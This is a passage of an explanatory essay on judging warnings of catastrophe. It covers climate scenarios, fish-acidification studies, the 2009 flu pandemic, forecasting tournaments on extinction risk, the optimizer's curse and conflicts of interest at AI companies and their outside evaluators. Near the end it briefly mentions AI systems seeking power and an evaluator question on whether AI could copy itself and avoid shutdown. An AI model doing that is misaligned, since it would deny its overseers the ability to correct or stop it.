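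Less than half of the fall in projected warming seems to support the defence that the warning worked because people responded to it by cutting emissions. Projected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under the old worst case. Hausfather, Peters and Forster compare current policies with the average of the old no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, and credit policy and technology with roughly 0.7°C of the fall. The other 1°C is the gap between that average and the worst case, which was never the likely outcome. They accept that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

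The designers also had to correct the optimistic end of the range, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the lowest scenarios had assumed. Every new scenario passes 1.5°C of warming, at least temporarily. Under the new high scenario, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate.

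Researchers had published strong criticism of the scenario's coal assumptions by 2017, nine years before its retirement. The critics included climate scientists such as Hausfather, who argued in 2020 against presenting it as the likely outcome, so the field did correct itself, but slowly. In August 2026 the American government went further and proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 and its successor from the existing National Climate Assessment. In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, Dessler (2026) called the proposal a serious mistake. Labelling the scenario an unlikely worst case would correct the error without hiding the research.

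### Fish in acidified water

Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide. Experiments published from 2009 suggested that the added acidity could change the behaviour of reef fish in extreme ways. Young clownfish normally avoid the smell of predators, but those raised in water with the carbon dioxide levels expected late this century swam towards it.

Jeff Clements and colleagues combined 91 studies of how acidified water affects fish behaviour in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme "decline effect"* (PLOS Biology, 2022). They measured each effect as a log ratio, ln(average in acidified water / average in normal water), and ignored its sign. The average was above 5 in studies from 2009 and 2010, which means the behaviour changed by a factor of more than about 150. In studies from 2015 to 2019 it was below 0.5, a factor of less than about 1.6.

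Clements and colleagues checked whether later studies found smaller effects because more of them tested cold-water species, older fish or behaviours unrelated to smell, and none of these explained the decline. Most of the large effects came from experiments with few fish, and these studies had often appeared in prestigious journals and attracted many citations. The team concluded that acidification has a negligible direct effect on fish behaviour.

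Philip Munday, who had led some of the original research, replied that the extreme decline was a statistical artefact. In the early experiments, fish in normal water often spent no time near the predator's smell. Dividing by zero is impossible, so Clements and colleagues had to replace the zeros with small numbers, and the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If fish in acidified water spend 90 per cent of their time near the smell, replacing the zero with 1 per cent gives a log ratio of 4.5, but using 0.01 per cent gives 9.1. Munday also said that the team had made errors in compiling the data and missed later studies with strong effects. When he corrected for all this, the extreme decline disappeared.

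Clements and colleagues answered that the decline remained after reanalysis, because the early results were themselves extreme. Munday's point about zeros is a good reason to distrust the factor of 150, but it doesn't explain the negligible effects that Timothy Clark and colleagues found on several of the same behaviours. Their experiments, published in 2020, tested more than 900 fish of six species. Munday and others objected that those experiments used different methods and fish of different ages. Clark was also a co-author of the 2022 analysis, so each side was defending its earlier work.

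The early warnings about fish behaviour were probably too strong. Small experiments produce some very large effects by chance, and journals tend to publish surprising results, so the average published effect in a new field can start out too large even if everyone is honest. Grants may have added to the exaggeration, but the analysis didn't measure their effect. It also didn't examine the separate evidence on whether acidification harms corals and shellfish.

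### The 2009 influenza pandemic

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu. The declaration activated contracts under which some governments had agreed to buy vaccines. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. The pandemic was milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating it to benefit drug companies.

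Some of the scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 pandemic guidance had a conflict of interest. Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ in June 2010 that these scientists had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from the guidance, and that WHO had not disclosed this. WHO also withheld the names of the emergency committee members who advised it in 2009, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. A June 2010 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of a lack of transparency and said the pandemic response had wasted money and caused unjustified fear.

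WHO then convened a committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It also criticised WHO for the secrecy, for handling conflicts of interest poorly and for lacking a good measure of a pandemic's severity. WHO had set up this review of its own conduct, so the review was not fully independent. A review of documents and interviews is also more likely to detect a bribe than an adviser who sincerely overrates a drug after years of working with its maker.

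The forecast was closer to what happened than the critics suggested. WHO's pandemic phases described how far a virus had spread, not how many people it would kill. When Margaret Chan, the director-general, declared the pandemic, she said she expected it to be of moderate severity. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested for it. A later study estimated that about 284,000 people died in the first year, with a plausible range of 152,000 to 575,000. That was roughly the toll of ordinary seasonal influenza, but far more of the dead were under 65.

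The British government's figures were further off. In July 2009 officials gave a worst case of 65,000 deaths for planning, and by the following March they had recorded 457. As with RCP8.5, newspapers put the worst case in headlines, where many readers would have taken it for a prediction. Vaccination explains little of the difference, because most of the vaccine arrived too late to prevent the main waves of infection.

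The company ties were a good reason to examine the advice on buying drugs and vaccines, because the companies could profit from it. The ties were a weaker reason to doubt that a new virus had spread around the world, because laboratories in many countries could check this.

### When a warned-of disaster doesn't happen

If a warning gave a disaster a low probability, the fact that it didn't happen is weak evidence against the warning. A dam with a 10 per cent chance of failing within 20 years will probably still be standing at the end. If engineers accurately give the same warning about 20 dams, and the dams fail independently, there is still a 12 per cent chance that none will fail. With 50 dams that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, so if none failed, it would be reasonable to think the engineers had exaggerated.

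Prevention can also make a correct warning look wrong. If the owner repairs the dam and it survives, that doesn't show the repair was unnecessary. But anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim that prevention worked, so the claim needs evidence, such as deep cracks found by the repair crew or failures of similar dams that weren't repaired. At Mammoth Lakes nobody could claim that prevention had worked, because a road out of town can't stop an eruption. Readers have to judge that warning by the earthquakes and the rising ground, and by how often such signs lead to eruptions elsewhere.

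Scientists can have a high rate of false alarms without exaggerating. Suppose failing to warn of an event does enough harm that a forecaster should warn whenever its probability is above 10 per cent. If the probability is usually just above that, nearly nine warnings in ten will be false alarms, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. A fair test compares the probabilities the forecaster gave with how often the events happened.

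Suppose someone uses a rule set in advance to collect every forecast a field made over 20 years, and finds 20 independent cases in which the scientists gave a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If disaster followed in only four, and nobody had done anything to prevent the others, the field would have a bad record. Accurate forecasters would see four or fewer disasters less than 1 per cent of the time. The evidence against the field would be stronger if the forecasts were still too high when rerun with the correct inputs, and if the scientists kept using the same method after learning of the error.

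Such a record would justify discounting the field's next warning, whoever paid for it, but it wouldn't show that grants had caused the errors.

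## Judging warnings about catastrophes that have never happened

Nobody can compile a track record for forecasts of human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. A town council can base its prior on how often slopes like its own collapse, but someone who hears that an engineered virus has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone has no similar cases to count. Their prior is therefore largely a matter of opinion, even though the prior mattered at least as much as bias in the council's calculation.

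### Who chooses to study extinction

People who think a risk is high are more likely to study it. This selection effect can give a field a larger share of worried scientists than the group it recruits from, even if no donor influences anyone and no one changes their mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 young scientists consider extinction this century a serious possibility. If 30 per cent of those 100 join the field, and 1 per cent of the other 900 do, the field has 30 worried members and 9 who aren't. About 77 per cent of the specialists would then be worried, compared with 10 per cent of the original 1,000.

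The 30 may still be right. Some of them may have worried because they had read the arguments carefully, and all of them will have since learned things that outsiders don't know. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who entered a field for reasons other than worry. Volcanologists, for example, can find volcanoes interesting without believing that a particular one will erupt.

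### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared specialists with skilled forecasters from outside their fields. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about events up to two years ahead. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or extinction risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanging written arguments and revising their forecasts.

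The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so for distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and scored well if they came close. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

In this table, "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive. The figures are medians and come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and from readers who quoted the full report.

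| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The specialists and superforecasters differed most in percentage points on AI, but the largest ratio was for engineered pathogens, where the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction was 100 times the superforecasters'. The two groups nearly agreed on natural pandemics, which have a long history. The estimates for engineered pathogens are the least reliable, because only 14 biorisk specialists answered the survey before the tournament and only 7 answered the one after it. The institute had moved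 the questions about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders feared that discussing them could spread dangerous information. In this case, funders influenced which questions people studied, but for a reason unrelated to what the answers might be.

Few participants in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) changed their minds, although they could win money by persuading others. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. In support, the researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable. Some participants blamed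 the lack of persuasion on the format, in which a reply to a comment could take more than a week. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, more conversation and a single subject. Eleven "concerned" specialists began with a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, began at 0.10 per cent. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Six of the concerned group had lowered their estimates, but three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public.

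The two groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

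### Scoring the tournament's short-term questions

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individually, forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. On this and three other tests of AI, specialists gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there their forecasts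 were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Specialists forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't settle the argument about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the specialists' from 2 to 6 per cent. Even if the two groups had agreed about the speed of progress, their medians would still have differed by a factor of six. Across all the resolved questions, participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on extinction.

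The superforecasters' record doesn't show that they are right either. They earned it on short-term questions, where the safest guess is often that nothing dramatic will happen. Someone who always guesses that will do well for years, and on extinction will be right until it happens. Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk, but the superforecasters' advantage at this came from predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and had spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

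The specialists' higher figures may be partly due to selection. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction risk is a major concern, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Estimates can also depend on the format in which people give them. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they gave percentages. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

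A reader who can't tell whether the specialists or the superforecasters are right about AI can weight each group's estimate by its chance of being right. Even odds give a 1.7 per cent chance of extinction, the average of the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. A reader who strongly distrusts the specialists, and gives them only a one-in-five chance of being right, gets 0.9 per cent. Even a reader who gives them no chance is left with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

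The groups disagree much less about smaller disasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. The median specialist gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Specialists thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100 was far less likely, giving it a 2 per cent chance if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly.

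### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimates of extinction risk are probably too high even if every forecaster is honest and nobody needs a grant. Suppose that three hazards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, and that each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct, or ten times too high. Any one estimate has a 33 per cent chance of being too high. But the largest of the three is too high unless all three escape that error, so its chance of being too high is

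1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70.

With ten hazards it is 98 per cent. A longer list gives more chances for a large error to put a hazard at the top, even though the forecasters are no worse at estimating the tenth hazard than the first.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it arises whenever people choose the best-looking of several uncertain options. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, a reference page on an effective altruism site, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a typical error of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. In a correction to some of their other figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart, because errors are then less likely to change the options' ranking.

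They recommended using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards what is normal for options of its kind. For hazards, it is convenient to work in powers of ten, so that 1 in 100 is −2. If m is the typical risk, T is how much true risks vary and E is the typical error, a standard version is

corrected risk = m + [T² / (T² + E²)] × (estimate − m).

Suppose the typical hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, so m is −5, and T is 1. An estimate of 1 in 100 with a typical error of a factor of ten (E = 1) becomes −3.5, or about 1 in 3,200. If the typical error is a factor of 100 (E = 2), the same estimate becomes −4.4, or 1 in 25,000. Two hazards with the same estimated risk can therefore need very different corrections. The result also depends on the starting point. If the typical hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the estimate with the larger error becomes 1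 in 630. Nobody has data to show which starting point is right.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (June 2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal applied the idea to rankings like the one in *The Precipice*, where the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a century at 10 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. Titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. The threats' true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare, a pattern titotal took from earthquakes, wars and other destructive events. About two-thirds of the researcher's estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Titotal based this error on how widely experts disagree in surveys.

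In the median run, the top-ranked threat looked about 60,000 times more dangerous than it was. With 10 threats instead of 100, the factor was about 1,000. Titotal also mixed well-understood threats with speculative ones, whose estimates had larger errors. The top speculative threat then looked 175 times more dangerous than the top well-understood one, although it was actually a quarter as dangerous.

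A commenter called dan.pandori replied that the result came entirely from the choice of inputs, which made the true risks vary too little and the errors too much. The assumptions are severe, because they leave almost no serious extinction risks in the simulation. The chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1 per cent is about 1 in 1,000. Estimates also can't exceed 100 per cent, so a 50,000-fold overestimate is possible only if the true risk is 1 in 50,000 or less. Titotal answered with a run that used smaller errors and more varied threats, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Titotal had already said that the assumed pattern of true risks was the part of the argument most likely to be wrong.

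Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that people had identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that evidence about real systems had accumulated since. Titotal argues that one early overestimate spread through a small community whose members influenced each other. They disagree about how independent the specialists are, which outsiders find hard to judge. More fundamentally, Jim Buhler doubted that anyone has a prior that covers both global health programmes and efforts to prevent extinction.

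The curse is a good reason to lower the top figure on a long list, and to lower it more when the evidence is thin. It doesn't justify dividing that figure by 50,000, and it doesn't make rankings useless. As the commenter MaxReith pointed out, if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to work on.

### A field with few donors

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, published a paper criticising the field's methods. They said that senior scholars had warned them privately that criticising leading figures could lose them funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism. They said some had tried to stop the paper after telling them that the community already welcomed criticism. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear of losing funding was justified,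 but they argued that a field can't be free if a handful of wealthy donors and their advisers direct it. They wanted more sources of money, open funding decisions and protection for whistleblowers.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry they had gone through this. He said he would be excited to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas and invited applications. Cremer and Kemp also said that many other members of the movement had disagreed with them respectfully and helped improve the paper.

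Fear of losing money can silence critics even if no donor would punish them, as the American economists who stopped using flagged words seem to show. An offer to fund critics helps, but outsiders can judge it only by finding out who received money and whether they could get a second grant after publishing something unwelcome. The larger risk is that funders' choices about whom to support can shift a whole field without changing anyone's mind, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

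Open Philanthropy also funded the institute's 2023 study of disagreement about AI, and the foundation's staff suggested some of the concerned participants. That could have made the concerned group more alike than a random set of specialists. But the institute also reported that experienced forecasters still put the risk near 1 in 1,000 after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject, which suggests that the foundation wasn't paying only for alarming numbers.

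### Who gains from warnings about AI

Charities and academic groups that work on AI safety can raise money more easily when donors think the risk is serious. Some of their staff may have turned down better-paid work, which gives them a personal reason to believe the sacrifice was necessary.

AI companies have reasons both to play down the danger of their products and to play it up. Fear can bring regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. But a system powerful enough to threaten humanity may also attract investors, and strict rules may be harder for small rivals to afford. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, some forecasters in the 2026 survey took this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. A sceptic could call the decision advertising, but holding back a product also loses sales, so outsiders can't learn much from the decision until they see the test results behind it.

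An AI company can gain from claiming both that future AI may be extremely dangerous and that the model it sells today is safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Both views suit Anthropic but may also be correct, so a reader should ask for separate evidence for each.

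The same newsletter reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

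Both resignations seem to go against self-interest, since people who leave these companies usually give up a good salary. They are strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because companies with thousands of employees will probably lose a few alarmed ones whether that risk is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the many who stay get no news coverage. Someone who resigns with a warning may also gain attention and a welcome from safety charities. The Center for AI Safety, which publicised Coxon's warning, is a charity that itself warns about extinction.

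Robinson's complaint about OpenAI deserves more weight than either person's view of humanity's chances of survival. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports and was well placed to see how the company produced them. Neither person's view of humanity's chances can rest on similar experience, because human extinction has never happened.

### Who can veto an evaluator's report

Outside evaluators can check what employees say if the company can't suppress their findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements that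 let METR and three other organisations publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are better than those in most of the company-run Danish drug trials, where the documents restricted the investigators' right to publish. They still leave the companies some control. An agreed scope can exclude the most worrying question, a redaction can remove the number a reader needs, and a delayed report may appear after the model is on sale. Either company could presumably also decline to renew access. Readers can look for reports that state what the company removed and how long it delayed them. The best sign would be a damaging report that came out on time, followed by another from the same evaluator.

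### Checks that don't need a record of past catastrophes

An explicit argument lets readers disagree with one step instead of trusting or rejecting a single number. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar sets out, divided the danger from AI into steps. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people could build AI systems able to plan and act strategically by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He then gave a 40 per cent chance that it would be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that do, and a 65 per cent chance that some would then cause enormous damage:

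0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.14.

A reader who thinks the third figure should be 10 per cent gets an overall estimate of 3 per cent instead, and can say exactly where they disagree. Breaking up the estimate doesn't make the inputs accurate, which is why the sceptics in the 2023 study distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. They said they would be more impressed by real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

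Intermediate predictions provide some of those demonstrations. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and names an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. The sceptic commits in writing to raising the estimate to 3.4 per cent if the event happens and lowering it to 0.4 per cent if it doesn't, which makes the result hard to explain away later. One of the most useful questions in the study was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer even to that question would probably close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups, so the answers in 2030 are unlikely to end the dispute.

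Critics with other funding, or none, can also find mistakes that a field's own members miss. After the institute published *Introducing LEAP*, about its continuing survey of AI specialists, outside readers noticed that it had misreported the answers to a question about what other people would conclude. The institute corrected both its report and its announcement. One of those readers, titotal, published a full explanation of the error and has had to defend the extinction simulation against the same sort of reader.
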